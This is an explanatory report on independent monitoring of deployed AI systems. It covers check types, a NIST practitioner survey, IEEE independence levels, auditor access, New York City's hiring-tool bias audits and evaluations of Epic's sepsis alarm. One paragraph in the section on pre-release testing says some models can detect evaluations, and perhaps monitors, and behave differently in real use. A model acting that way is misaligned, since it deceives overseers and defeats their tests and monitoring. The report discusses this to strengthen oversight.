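# Independent monitoring of what deployed AI systems do and cause

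## What it means to monitor behaviour and outcomes independently

Monitoring a deployed AI system means gathering evidence about it once it is in real use. Each piece of evidence is a signal, such as a log of the system's answers, a customer's complaint, a camera recording or a patient's test result. The developer (the organisation that builds the system) and the deployer (the organisation that puts it to use) hold most of the signals, and one company can be both. They also stand to lose money or reputation when the signals are bad. This is the main reason for wanting independent monitoring, which is done by people whom the developer and deployer do not control.

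Software companies monitored their running products long before modern AI. By 2008, as Rao, Keller and colleagues recount in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (2026), the industry was settling on DevOps, a set of practices that includes automated testing throughout a program's life, and a version for machine learning followed. They wrote for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and judge that these tools cover only a small part of what more advanced AI systems need. An AI system with correct settings and complete paperwork can still give wrong answers or leave people worse off, so it matters whether a checker has examined the settings, the paperwork, the answers or the effects on people.

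### Four kinds of check

A configuration check verifies that a system's version, settings, permissions and safeguards are what they should be. A compliance check verifies that the documents, tests, notices and procedures required by a rule exist and comply with it. Behaviour monitoring tracks what the system outputs or does in real use. Outcome monitoring tracks what happens to people, organisations or property as a result of that use.

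An AI system can match its approved design and still break the law. Suppose an electricity supplier puts an AI assistant on its website and phone line to answer questions about bills. Engineers compare the live system with the approved design. The model version is right, the assistant can read accounts but cannot alter them, and the filter for abusive language is on, so the system passes. A compliance officer then notices that the mobile page lacks the legally required notice telling customers that they are dealing with a machine. The engineers' check missed this because the approved design lacked the notice too.

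The supplier adds the notice, files the test report that the law also requires, and passes the compliance check. Three weeks later, an employee reading transcripts finds that the assistant has been telling customers they have 30 days to dispute a bill, when the real limit is 60. The test report was genuine, but none of the fifty questions it covered was about this deadline.

After the correction, reviewers find the answers accurate and polite. Over the winter, however, disconnections rise among customers who are behind on their bills. These customers used to speak to a clerk, who would hear that they were short of money and offer a payment plan. The assistant answers only the question typed, and customers who have never heard of payment plans do not ask for one. No single transcript contains an error. Someone can detect the harm only by matching the list of disconnected homes to the list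 of customers who used the assistant, then comparing those customers with similar ones who spoke to a clerk.

Configuration checks are still useful. A script can compare every setting on every server with an approved list in seconds, so the check can cover the whole system, while a reviewer of transcripts can usually manage only a sample. The checks can also be run before the first customer arrives, and so can prevent a harm that the other methods would only record. They are essential after a fault as well. To explain the 30-day answers, the supplier's engineers have to know which model, instructions and reference documents were live on the days in question. Without that record, they cannot tie the fault to a cause or be sure that they have removed it. However, a configuration check only compares the system with its approved design, so it cannot detect mistakes in the design itself.

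The National Academies' *Independent Verification and Validation of Critical Software*, a chapter from a US study of the Space Shuttle's software, draws a related engineering distinction between verification (showing that the software matches its specification) and validation (showing that the system meets its operational goals). According to the chapter, reviewing only the process of building software does not guarantee a good product, because in a large system nobody can know beforehand every issue that such a review must address. But an exhaustive review of the product costs too much, so the committee thought the added confidence from a process review was worth having. Similarly, compliance checks show that an organisation has taken the required steps, but their value depends on how well the rule's writers foresaw the ways the system could fail.

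Behaviour monitoring can catch faults that nobody foresaw, if someone knows what a right answer looks like. It covers only the system's own inputs and outputs. Anthropic uses a tool called Clio to study patterns of use in conversations with its Claude models. Rao and colleagues cite a caution from Clio's makers that chat data do not directly reveal the full effects of AI on society and cannot establish what a user intended.

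Outcome monitoring comes closest to what people care about, but it is slow and hard to interpret. A rise in disconnections, for example, might be due to a cold winter or higher prices rather than the AI system. The data also tend to be split among several parties. Stein and Dunlop (2024), in *Safe beyond sale*, an essay for the Ada Lovelace Institute, separate information on how people use an AI application from information on the harms and incidents that follow, and point out that cloud hosts, application providers, users and affected people each have access to different parts of it. The electricity supplier holds both its transcripts and its disconnection records, but the company that sold it the model may have neither. According to Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, few existing resources for evaluating AI address both how people design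 and deploy a system and what outcomes it produces.

### Why testing before release does not settle the matter

Developers now commonly test their systems before release, but even better tests are unlikely to make monitoring unnecessary, partly because most AI systems can give different answers to the same request. A test that finds no faults therefore covers only a sample of the answers a system could give. If a fault occurs at random in one conversation out of ten thousand, a test of a thousand conversations will miss it about nine times in ten (0.9999 to the power of 1,000 is roughly 0.90). An electricity supplier with 50,000 conversations a month can expect the fault to occur in about five of them.

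That calculation is optimistic because it assumes that the test conversations resemble the real ones. Users bring inputs and purposes that testers did not think of. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026) gives the example of Tay, a 2016 Microsoft chatbot that people used in unintended ways after its release. Conditions also change when the supplier alters its tariffs, an engineer connects the assistant to a new database, or customers learn which phrases get results. The paper also notes that users change their behaviour in response to a system's outputs, which can amplify an initially small bias. Tests on historical data do not include this feedback loop.

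Some models can also detect that they are being evaluated, which Rao and colleagues treat as grounds for suspecting that such models behave differently in tests and in use. Vadlamani and colleagues mention the Volkswagen emissions scandal, in which cars polluted less in tests than on the road. Engineers wrote that deception into the cars' software, whereas a language model may learn during training to behave differently when tested, without anyone intending it. Monitoring in real use helps because it observes the behaviour that matters, but a model that can detect a test may also detect a monitor. Rao and colleagues list detecting deceptive behaviour as an unsolved difficulty of monitoring too.

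Release tests are still as necessary with monitoring in place, because they find faults before they harm anyone. Testers can also use what monitors find in deployed systems in the next round of tests.

### What practitioners told NIST

AI 800-4, a study by Rao and colleagues that NIST published in March 2026, is a broad survey of the difficulties of monitoring deployed AI systems. Its authors were mostly from NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. They started from 23 papers and drafted a set of monitoring categories, partly with suggestions from three language models. In April and May 2025 they held three online workshops: one with 33 federal officials, one with 26 outside experts, and one with 157 attendees from industry, academia and elsewhere, who criticised the draft. (These figures sum to 216, but the study gives a total of over 250.) The reading list grew to 87 papers, and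 two reviewers sorted the workshop statements by category and by type of problem. Nobody recorded the sessions, so the quotations come from notes. AI 800-4 is good evidence of what practitioners find hard, but it doesn't measure how often monitoring fails or which methods work best.

The authors arrived at six categories:

- functionality: whether the system continues to work as intended
- operational: whether the service stays consistent across its infrastructure
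- human factors: whether people get transparent, high-quality results from it
- security: whether it withstands attack and misuse
- compliance: whether it adheres to laws, standards, controls and guidelines
- large-scale impacts: whether it promotes "human flourishing", a phrase that also appears in the White House's AI plan of July 2025.

Compliance is one of six categories and, like operational monitoring, drew a smaller share of both the workshop statements and the papers. People mostly wanted to know how to measure functionality, but for compliance they were unsure what to check, since the rules keep changing and differ from place to place. Functionality, human factors and security correspond roughly to behaviour monitoring, while operational monitoring lies somewhere between configuration and behaviour.

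The scheme covers outcomes least well. To keep the task manageable, Rao and colleagues included only measurements of an AI system and the components that interact with it directly, leaving out society-wide indicators, economic trends and the spread of models. Even their category of large-scale impacts concerns properties of the system that have wide effects. The disconnected households would fall at the edge of this scope or outside it. Some workshop attendees noticed this gap and asked how to define impact. One paper in the review raises the harder problem of how an incident log could capture a harm that is spread over thousands of people and perhaps invisible in any one of them.

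The attendees said that customers would have to want monitoring before anyone had a reason to pay for it, that makers and deployers face few requirements to worry about harm to people, and that a habit of moving fast and breaking things persists even where mistakes have serious consequences. Companies gain little from reporting incidents, and much of the relevant information is proprietary. One attendee asked about companies' checks on themselves, "How do we trust internal compliance monitoring when there are many compliance failures?" AI 800-4 does not answer this question. It is one participant's question and not a finding about how often internal monitors fail, but it illustrates the reason for separating monitoring from development.

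### How to tell whether a monitor works

Workshop attendees also brought up two ways monitors mislead themselves. One is the streetlight effect, the tendency to search where data are easy to get. The other is Goodhart's law, by which a statistical regularity tends to break down once people use it as a target. Both concern proxies, which are measures used in place of the thing that matters because they are easier to get. The electricity supplier might count conversations that end without a transfer to a clerk as resolved. If managers then reward a high count, they will get an assistant that wears customers out.

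Measuring how well a proxy or an alarm performs requires ground truth, the best available record of what was correct or what happened. This is the supplier's own billing rules for the 30-day error, and the record of whose power went off for the disconnections. Ground truth is often the scarcest item. According to research cited by Rao and colleagues, correct labels for a deployed system's outputs often come late, are expensive or do not exist.

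Coverage, sensitivity and positive predictive value are three further measures of a monitor's performance. Suppose the assistant handles 50,000 conversations a month, 40,000 typed and 10,000 by phone, and an automatic alarm scans the typed ones for wrong statements about money. Coverage is the share of a system's activity that the monitor can observe, here 80%. Suppose also that staff read all the typed conversations and find 200 with a wrong statement. The alarm had flagged 480 conversations, of which 120 contained a wrong statement. Sensitivity is the share of real problems that the alarm catches, here 120 out of 200, or 60%. Positive predictive value is the share of alarms that identify real problems, here 120 out of 480, or 25%.

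If the phone conversations contained another 150 wrong statements, the alarm would have caught 120 out of 350, about a third, and the 60% figure would not show this. Positive predictive value also depends on how common the problem is. If wrong statements were ten times rarer, the same alarm would catch about 12 of them and raise some 360 false alarms, so only about 3% of its alarms would be real. Staff would soon have reason to ignore them. Positive predictive value is also easier to measure than sensitivity, because a company can learn it just by following up its alarms. To measure sensitivity, someone has to go through conversations that raised no alarm. This is tedious, and a company in no hurry to find more faults can easily put it off.

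### Technical, managerial and financial independence

Whoever runs a monitor decides what it covers, where to set the alarm and whether to look through the unflagged cases. The most useful definition of independence in such decisions comes from IEEE 1012, an engineering standard for checking software. IEEE (2005), the professional body for electrical and electronics engineers, published the 2004 edition, which defines independence along three dimensions. IEEE (2025) has since published a newer edition, and NASA's *SWE-141*, an entry in its software handbook, keeps the same three dimensions. The standard was written for software projects, but its definitions also apply to monitoring AI systems with little adjustment.

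Technical independence requires checkers who took no part in building the software and form their own understanding of the problem. They should use their own tools, or at least test any shared tool for errors that could hide errors in the software. An outsider who grades the electricity assistant's answers with the developer's grading program lacks this kind of independence.

Managerial independence requires a separate organisation to be responsible for the check. That organisation chooses what to examine, which techniques to use and when. It also reports its findings without prior approval or pressure from the developers.

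Financial independence requires someone outside the development organisation to control the checkers' budget, so that nobody can divert the money or use it as a threat. In AI, the checkers' personal finances are also a problem. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for outside audits of the leading AI companies, notes that many experts in the field hold shares in those companies. It calls for public registers of conflicts of interest, cooling-off periods for people who move between auditor and company, and limits on the other services auditors may sell.

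IEEE grades five common arrangements on the three dimensions:

| Form | Arrangement | Technical | Managerial | Financial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classical | A separate organisation checks | Rigorous | Rigorous | Rigorous |
| Modified | The checker reports to the main contractor, which also does some or all of the building | Rigorous | Conditional | Rigorous |
| Integrated | A separate organisation works side by side with the developers | Conditional | Rigorous | Rigorous |
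| Internal | The developer's own staff check, preferably people who did not build the software | Conditional | Conditional | Conditional |
| Embedded | Staff of the developer work beside the builders and see that they follow procedure | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |

A monitor can have one kind of independence and lack another, because who is on the team, whom it reports to and who pays for it are separate decisions. In the early 1990s, the safety and quality office at NASA's Johnson Space Center reported to the centre's director and not to the Shuttle program, so it was managerially independent of the program. But part of its money for checking software came from the program, and the National Academies concluded that it was not financially independent. A consultancy that an AI developer hires to review its monitoring may be less independent than that office was, because the developer is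 both its client and its source of income, even if the consultancy's staff are new to the work and use their own tools.

Public funding does not guarantee independence. Officials at NIST's AI centre, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, were recently asked to report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026). This reporting line raises the concern that a political office, rather than a developer, could direct the centre's work, which a secure budget would not prevent.

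Independence also has disadvantages. The US Air Force told the National Academies' committee that the further a checking team stood from the developers' daily work, the longer its findings took to reach them. If an AI system changes every few weeks, a late finding may concern a version no longer in use. IEEE says the advantage of internal checkers is their knowledge of the system, which can sometimes outweigh the loss of objectivity. How much each arrangement changes what checkers report is an empirical question, and pollution control and banking have a longer record on it than AI.

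### Access

The standard's three dimensions of independence leave out access, which a software customer can usually secure by contract. A researcher or regulator who wants to examine a company's chatbot has to obtain access to the data, systems and staff, and the right to publish the findings. A university group with its own grant and methods may be independent in every sense of the standard and still see only what any member of the public can see by typing questions.

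More independent monitors tend to have less access. Vadlamani and colleagues rank the usual parties by how much they can see. Internal teams can examine a model's inner workings and training data, trusted outside auditors and regulators commonly get partial views, and independent researchers and users see only inputs and outputs. But users encounter failures that never occur in a laboratory, so internal teams do not see everything despite having the most access.

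Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) found in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* that the amount of access an auditor needs depends on the question. They simulated audits, varying how much of a model's internals the auditor could see, how many queries the auditor could make, and how large a program the auditor could train to analyse the results. More queries and computing helped more than access to the internals when the auditor was estimating whether a model treated two groups differently. Access to the internals was decisive, however, when the auditor had to detect whether a developer had passed off the model's response to one input as its response to another. For detecting lies by language models, some access to the internals helped a great deal, but further access added little.

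The first two experiments used small classifiers that the researchers trained themselves, so the exact rates of exchange will probably not hold for commercial systems. The experiments also concern tests of a model, while outcome monitoring needs a different kind of access. An auditor who could see all of the electricity assistant's inner workings but not the disconnection records would not find the households that lost power.

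Goyal and colleagues describe a choice between a few evaluators placed inside companies, who see a great deal, and a larger group of outsiders with more independence and less access. Laws in New York City, California and the European Union have begun to require audits or related assessments, but how much auditors may see and publish remains in dispute. According to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026), Anthropic and OpenAI have sought significant control over what outside evaluators make public, out of concern for trade secrets. Some of that concern is legitimate, since a full account of a model's workings could help a competitor or an attacker. But an evaluator who needs the company's consent to publish has lost part of the managerial independence that IEEE describes, however much data the contract lets them see.

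## New York City's hiring-algorithm law and the limits of compliance checks

New York City was the first jurisdiction in the world to require bias audits of commercial algorithms, according to *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024). The city enacted the requirement, Local Law 144, in 2021 and began enforcing it in July 2023. The law covers software that helps employers screen job applicants or choose staff for promotion, such as a program that scores CVs.

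An employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has examined it for bias within the past year. The employer must post a summary of the results on its website. At least ten business days before using the tool, it must also tell candidates who live in the city that it will use the tool and which qualifications or characteristics the tool assesses. The notice must explain how to request another selection process or an accommodation, if one is available, but the law does not require employers to offer an alternative. Fines range from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day.

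The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law, defined its scope in the *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023). The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a person's. Two employers with the same CV-scoring program can therefore have different duties, depending on how much weight each says it gives the score.

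### The impact ratio

The main figure in a bias audit is the impact ratio, which compares how often a tool advances people from different groups:

impact ratio = selection rate of the group ÷ selection rate of the most selected group

A group's selection rate is the share of its applicants whom the tool advances. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación et al., 2025) gives an example in which 100 men and 100 women apply and the tool advances 50 men and 40 women. The selection rates are 0.5 and 0.4, and dividing each rate by the higher one gives an impact ratio of 1 for men and 0.8 for women. Auditors do the same calculation for racial and ethnic groups, and for combinations such as Asian women.

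US federal agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact, a rule of thumb called the four-fifths rule, but Local Law 144 sets no such threshold. In its 2023 FAQ, *Automated Employment Decision Tools*, the department told employers that the law requires no specific action whatever the audit's result, although other anti-discrimination laws still apply. The audit therefore has no passing or failing result, and an employer complies by having a recent one and publishing it.

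When a tool scores applicants instead of selecting them, auditors use the share of each group that scores above the median of all applicants. The department's rule includes a worked example of a tool that rates applicants for "culture fit". Three of twelve Asian women score above the median, compared with twelve of sixteen Hispanic men, so the women's impact ratio is 0.25/0.75, or 0.33. Under Local Law 144, an employer with this result could keep using the tool.

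The calculation is a modest form of behaviour monitoring, since it normally uses records of what the tool did with real applicants. But the city enforces only a compliance check of whether the employer has a valid audit, has posted it and has notified candidates.

### What the ratio leaves out

Employers rarely have reason to use the median score as their cutoff. Suppose 100 men and 100 women receive scores, and 52 of the men and 48 of the women score above the median. The audit will show an impact ratio of 0.92 for women. But if the employer interviews only the top 20 scorers, and 15 of them are men, the impact ratio for women in interview selection is 0.05/0.15, or 0.33. For this reason, Gerchick and colleagues recommend that auditors measure disparities across the whole range of scores.

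Pooling data with other companies can also hide an employer's own results. Several employers that use the same tool may share one audit if each contributes data, and an employer new to the tool need not contribute any. The employers don't have to be hiring for the same type of job. Suppose a tool advances 450 of 900 men and 450 of 900 women at a large company, but 50 of 100 men and 20 of 100 women at a small one. The small company's ratio for women is 0.20/0.50, or 0.4. The pooled ratio is 0.47/0.50, or 0.94, and both companies may post it. Gerchick and colleagues collected every audit they could find from July 2023 to early November 2024, which came to 116 audits in 44 reports. They often could not tell how much of the data in a report came from the employer that posted it.

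When there is too little real data, auditors may use test data, for which the department set no requirements. About 16% of the reports used test data. Some auditors generated applicants' scores with a random-number function, so the ratios calculated from them contain no information about how the tool treats anyone.

Many applicants do not state their race or sex, and the department forbids auditors to infer it. In 83% of the audits, this information was missing for at least some applicants. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how much these applicants could change each impact ratio. In the example with 40 of 100 women selected, suppose the tool also assessed 30 applicants of unknown sex. If all 30 were women and the tool rejected them all, the women's selection rate would be 40/130 and their impact ratio 0.62. If it selected them all, the rate would be 70/130 and the ratio 1.08. Among published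 ratios that allowed this calculation, 70% could have been below 0.8 in the worst case. The researchers acknowledge that the worst case is unlikely, and the figure falls to 28% if the applicants with missing data have the same demographic mix as the others.

Even a complete and accurate ratio describes only one step in hiring. A tool might advance men and women at equal rates and an interviewer might then reject most of the women, but the audit need not record who got the job. It also gives no ratio for human screeners, so, as Wright and colleagues point out, a candidate cannot judge whether a human reviewer would be more biased than the tool. The required calculations also leave out age and disability.

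### Who chooses and pays the auditor

The employer hires the auditor, although the tool's vendor may commission an audit for its customers to use. The department does not approve auditors, but it disqualifies anyone who helped develop, distribute or use the tool, who works for the employer or vendor, or who has a direct or material indirect financial interest in either.

These conditions provide some technical independence, but the IEEE standard's other two dimensions, managerial and financial independence, are weak because the client picks the auditor and pays the fee. An auditor who reports low ratios may lose the client to a competitor. Researchers have studied this conflict of interest experimentally among pollution auditors in India.

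Auditors also depend on their clients for access. According to Wright and colleagues, usually neither the employer nor its auditor can directly examine the vendor's model and training data. Cen and Alur (2024) note in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* that the city's rules largely let the auditor decide how to access the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

One auditing firm said tools had "passed" its standards even when demographic data were missing for the vast majority of applicants. Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which this firm had failed a tool. The firm may be lenient, but its clients may also have chosen not to publish audits that their tools failed.

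### How many employers posted audits

In October and November 2023, Wright and colleagues had 155 Cornell University students look for audits and notices as a job seeker would. The researchers drew 391 employers at random from a list of companies that had hired recent Cornell graduates, leading internship providers, and employers from a pilot search for published audits. Because it included the pilot employers, the list probably over-represents companies that comply. Students spent up to 30 minutes on each employer, searching its website and profiles on two job sites. The researchers then checked the students' findings and emailed employers to ask about anything the students had missed.

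They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. Only 11 employers had posted both. Among the 267 employers then advertising jobs in the city, 14 had posted an audit and 12 a notice.

It would be wrong to conclude that the other 95% broke the law. Wright and colleagues list seven possible explanations for a missing document. The employer may:

- use no such tool
- be unaware of the law
- have decided that its tool is out of scope
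- still be looking for an auditor
- have an audit and be withholding it
- send its notices by email or post
- have put the documents somewhere the students did not find.

Only some of these are breaches, and an outsider cannot tell which applies. The researchers call this "null compliance". Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' emails, 23 said the law did not apply to them. To test that claim, someone would have to see how much weight each employer gave the tool's output.

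Several auditors told researchers in a companion study that employers had paid for an audit of a covered tool and then declined to post it. Withholding an audit can make financial sense. The maximum fine for one continuing violation is $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year, while a published ratio below 0.8 could help someone win a discrimination case that costs the employer more.

### Whether the audits are useful evidence

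Defenders of the law can rightly point out that it produced evidence that would otherwise not exist, since the 116 audits are public because of it, and not all of them are flattering. Wright and colleagues found that only nine of 386 ratios were below 0.8, which fits the suspicion that employers post good results and hide bad ones. In the larger collection, however, Gerchick and colleagues found at least one ratio below 0.8 in 53% of audits. These findings are compatible because a single audit can contain more than 20 ratios, and one low ratio is enough for the audit to be counted in the 53%.

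The evidence is much less useful for deciding whether a particular employer's tool discriminates. A ratio calculated from pooled data cannot show which employer is responsible for a low result, or rule out discrimination by any one employer when the result is high. Tools are also hard to follow over time. Gerchick and colleagues found 2024 successors for only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023, and some employers and auditors had overwritten the old report with the new one. Many of these defects would be easy to fix. The researchers propose a public register of audits, version numbers for tools, and a duty to keep old reports available.

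Wright and colleagues think the law is most likely to do good inside companies, by making employers measure what their tools do and ask whether they need them. One employer told them it had stopped using such tools for jobs in New York City, but nobody knows whether the applicants were better off, since human screeners can discriminate too.

### The Comptroller's audit of enforcement

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of the city's enforcement of the law between July 2023 and June 2025. The city department that enforces the law had examined the published bias audits of 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's staff examined the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases, according to the law firm DLA Piper's summary, *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers*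 (2026). *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, by Timko and Schmidt, reports that the problems concerned the quality of the bias audits, the auditors' independence, the data and methods, and public posting. Timko and Schmidt write for DCI, a consultancy that sells these bias audits and would benefit if employers expected stricter enforcement, but their main figures match DLA Piper's.

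If all 17 cases were real breaches and included the one that the department found, the department's review caught about 6% of them. That figure would rise if some of the 17 turn out not to be breaches. But these were the easy cases, because the 32 companies came from publications by Cornell researchers and the American Civil Liberties Union that identified employers with posted audits, which excluded any employer that had posted nothing. The department had also neglected its own enforcement workbook and had not consulted the city's technology office.

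Otherwise the department relied mainly on complaints. When the Comptroller's staff made test calls about hiring tools to 311, the city's information line, 75% of the calls never reached the department. One caller was told to complain to the employer. Better routing would solve only part of the problem. The department asks complainants for the name and type of the tool, and candidates who received no notice will often not know that one was used.

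The department replied that limited resources had led it to rely on complaints, and that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance. It had few means of finding such evidence, so this is not very reassuring. It accepted 10 of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part, and promised to track complaints properly, monitor the yearly audits and ask for demonstrations of tools. But it would not commit to researching why complaints were so rare, searching for breaches without waiting for complaints, or fully investigating the cases the Comptroller had found. Wright and colleagues say that the law gives the department no proactive powers of investigation, while the Comptroller concluded that the department may enforce the law proactively.

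The department gained a new commissioner, Sam Levine, in early 2026, along with more money and staff. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), a law firm's November alert, lists algorithmic decision-making among his early priorities and advises companies to inventory their hiring tools. New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) orders a study of how such tools affect employees. The study could provide some of the outcome evidence that bias audits lack.

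Illinois has gone further. Since January 2026, its amended Human Rights Act has both required notice and prohibited the discriminatory use of AI in employment decisions, according to the Washington Legal Foundation (2026). An employer there can violate the AI provisions if its tool discriminates against applicants, whereas Local Law 144 penalises only a failure to audit, publish or notify.

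## A sepsis alarm tested by the hospitals that used it

Hospital records show what happened to patients after a program scored them, the kind of evidence that New York's bias audits lack. Researchers have used these records to test alarms for sepsis, a reaction to infection that damages the organs. Sepsis contributes to about one in three hospital deaths in the United States (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024, *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*). Early treatment saves lives, so an alarm that detected sepsis before doctors and nurses did would be valuable.

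Epic Systems sells software that many US hospitals use to keep patient records. In 2018 it released the Epic Sepsis Model, a formula that turns data from a patient's record, including any antibiotics, into a score from 0 to 100. The software recalculates the score every 15 to 20 minutes. The score is meant to be the percentage chance that the patient will develop sepsis in the next six hours, according to Michigan Medicine's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike*. Each hospital chooses the score that sets off the alarm, and Epic suggested a threshold between 5 and 8.

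Epic developed the formula on records from three health care organisations and included it in software that its customers already had. Fierce Healthcare reported in *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients* that 170 customers, representing hundreds of hospitals, were using it by 2021. At that time, the FDA, which regulates medical devices in the US, had not authorised any AI tool for detecting sepsis. Hospitals that wanted to know how well the alarm worked had mainly Epic's own figures, many of them in documents that no outside scientist had reviewed.

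### The test at Michigan Medicine

In 2021 researchers at the University of Michigan published what they described as the first independent validation of the model. They compared its scores with the records of 27,697 adults who had 38,455 stays at Michigan Medicine, the university's hospital system, between December 2018 and October 2019. They counted a stay as sepsis if it met the surveillance criteria of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, or if it had a diagnosis code for sepsis together with two signs of inflammation and one of organ failure within six hours. By this measure, 2,552 stays (about 7%) involved sepsis.

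The researchers first measured how well the scores separated patients with sepsis from the rest. The usual measure is the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. An AUC of 1 means the model ranks every such pair correctly, and 0.5 is no better than chance. The AUC at Michigan was 0.63, compared with 0.76 to 0.83 in Epic's documents.

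Michigan Medicine set its alarm at a score of six, within Epic's suggested range. At that threshold, the alarm would have missed 1,709 of the 2,552 sepsis cases, a sensitivity of 33%. It would have gone off in 18% of all stays, and only 12% of those stays involved sepsis (the positive predictive value).

### Counting alarms when few patients have sepsis

It is easier to see what these percentages mean for a ward by scaling them to 1,000 hospital stays:

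| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis | 22 | 44 | 66 |
| No sepsis | 159 | 775 | 934 |
| Total | 181 | 819 | 1,000 |

Staff would answer 181 alarms to find 22 cases of sepsis. Choosing 181 patients at random would find about 12, so the model did only slightly better than chance. Doctors were already treating many of the 22. Only about five had not received antibiotics in time, so roughly one alarm in 38 gave a useful warning.

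Most of the false alarms come from the sheer number of patients without sepsis. The model wrongly flagged only 17% of them, but 17% of 934 is far more than 33% of 66. In general,

positive predictive value = (sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ (sensitivity × prevalence + false alarm rate × (1 − prevalence))

where prevalence is the share of patients who have the condition and the false alarm rate is the share of healthy patients whom the model flags. If only 20 patients in 1,000 had sepsis, the same alarm would find about 7 of them and raise 167 false alarms, and 4% of its alarms would be right. With 200 cases in 1,000, the figure would be about 33%. Better sensitivity helps less than one might expect. If the alarm had caught 90% of Michigan's cases with the same false alarm rate, nearly three alarms in four would still have been false.

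The AUC does not reflect any of this, because it is based on comparing a patient who has sepsis with one who does not, regardless of how rare sepsis is. A hospital deciding whether to buy an alarm therefore cannot tell from its AUC how many alerts its nurses will have to answer.

The formula also assumes that sensitivity and the false alarm rate are the same at every hospital, but in practice they vary. University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes a later study of nine hospitals, in which the model performed worse where sepsis was more common and more patients had cancer or several illnesses. Higher prevalence makes an alarm more likely to be right, but hospitals with more sepsis also tend to have patients whose sepsis is harder to predict.

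### When the alarm changes the outcome

An alarm that helps doctors prevent sepsis can look less accurate in the records used to evaluate it. Suppose 60 of 1,000 patients would develop sepsis if nobody intervened. An alarm flags 200 patients, including 40 of those 60, so its sensitivity is 67% and its positive predictive value is 20%. Doctors treat the flagged patients early and prevent sepsis in 20 of them. The records now show 40 cases, of which the alarm flagged 20. An analyst using these records would calculate a sensitivity of 50% and a positive predictive value of 10%. Both figures would be even lower if treatment had prevented more cases.

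Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026) simulated this effect in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*. When a model raised the share of patients receiving treatment by 16 percentage points, its apparent positive predictive value was about 65% too low, although its predictions were as good as before. They warn that a hospital could therefore abandon an effective model.

The bias can also make an alarm look more accurate than it is. Under a common definition called Sepsis-3, a patient counts as having sepsis only if the patient shows signs of organ failure and doctors have taken a culture and given antibiotics. An alarm that prompts doctors to order cultures and antibiotics can therefore help create the cases it seems to predict.

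The simplest way to avoid both problems is to run the model silently before launch, recording its scores without showing them to anyone. *Evaluation and Monitoring* (2026), a handbook chapter for academic medical centres, recommends this for every clinical AI tool. Kamran and colleagues note that the Michigan researchers achieved something similar by leaving out stays in which the alarm could have reached staff. With those stays left out, Michigan's low AUC is unlikely to reflect an alarm that was helping patients. Such an alarm can lower the AUC, and *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, by van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025), suggests that this might explain a result like Michigan's.

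Running an alarm silently is harder once staff depend on it. A hospital could withhold the alarm from a random sample of patients and measure its accuracy among them, but Ansari and colleagues point out that this may put those patients at risk. They propose estimating how many cases the extra treatment prevented and adding them back. In the example above, adding back the 20 prevented cases restores the correct figures. But someone has to estimate that number, usually from records in which doctors treated the patients who seemed to need it most, so simply comparing treated and untreated patients would mislead. The method also assumes one prediction per patient, so it does not yet suit a score that changes every 15 minutes.

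Van Amsterdam and colleagues would rather measure whether patients do better, because a model can predict well and still do harm. They imagine a hospital that gives radiotherapy only to the cancer patients who a model predicts will live longest. Patients with fast-growing tumours have the worst prospects, but their tumours respond best to radiotherapy. When the hospital stops treating them, they die sooner, which fits the model's predictions and raises its AUC. The researchers recommend detecting this kind of harm with a trial that gives the model to a random selection of caregivers and compares their patients' outcomes with those of other caregivers' patients.

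### Whether the alarm comes before the doctors

An alarm may also be accurate only because its inputs reflect what doctors already suspect. If a doctor suspects sepsis and orders antibiotics, a formula that includes antibiotics will produce a higher score. When the patient later meets the definition of sepsis, the alarm is counted as correct, even though it gave the doctor no new information.

Kamran and colleagues tested for this in 77,582 stays at Michigan Medicine, 3,766 of them with sepsis. In 85% of the sepsis cases, clinicians had ordered a blood culture, a lactate test, antibiotics or fluids before the patient met the definition. The researchers then calculated the model's accuracy three times, each time ignoring scores after a different point in the patient's stay:

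| Scores counted | AUC | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scores until discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Only those before the patient met the definition of sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only those before the first order suggesting suspicion | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

The same model looks excellent or useless depending on the cutoff, and only the last row describes warnings that could have alerted a doctor who did not yet suspect sepsis. Part of the fall in AUC happens simply because a patient's record contains less information early on. To check this, the researchers built a simple model that ignored doctors' orders. Its AUC also fell, from 0.60 to 0.51, but less than that of Epic's model, which fell from 0.62 to 0.47.

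Other hospitals found similar problems with timing. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) measured a median warning time of zero minutes in two county emergency departments in Texas. In a study reported by EHRIntelligence, clinicians had typically acted 68 to 145 minutes before the score crossed the higher thresholds.

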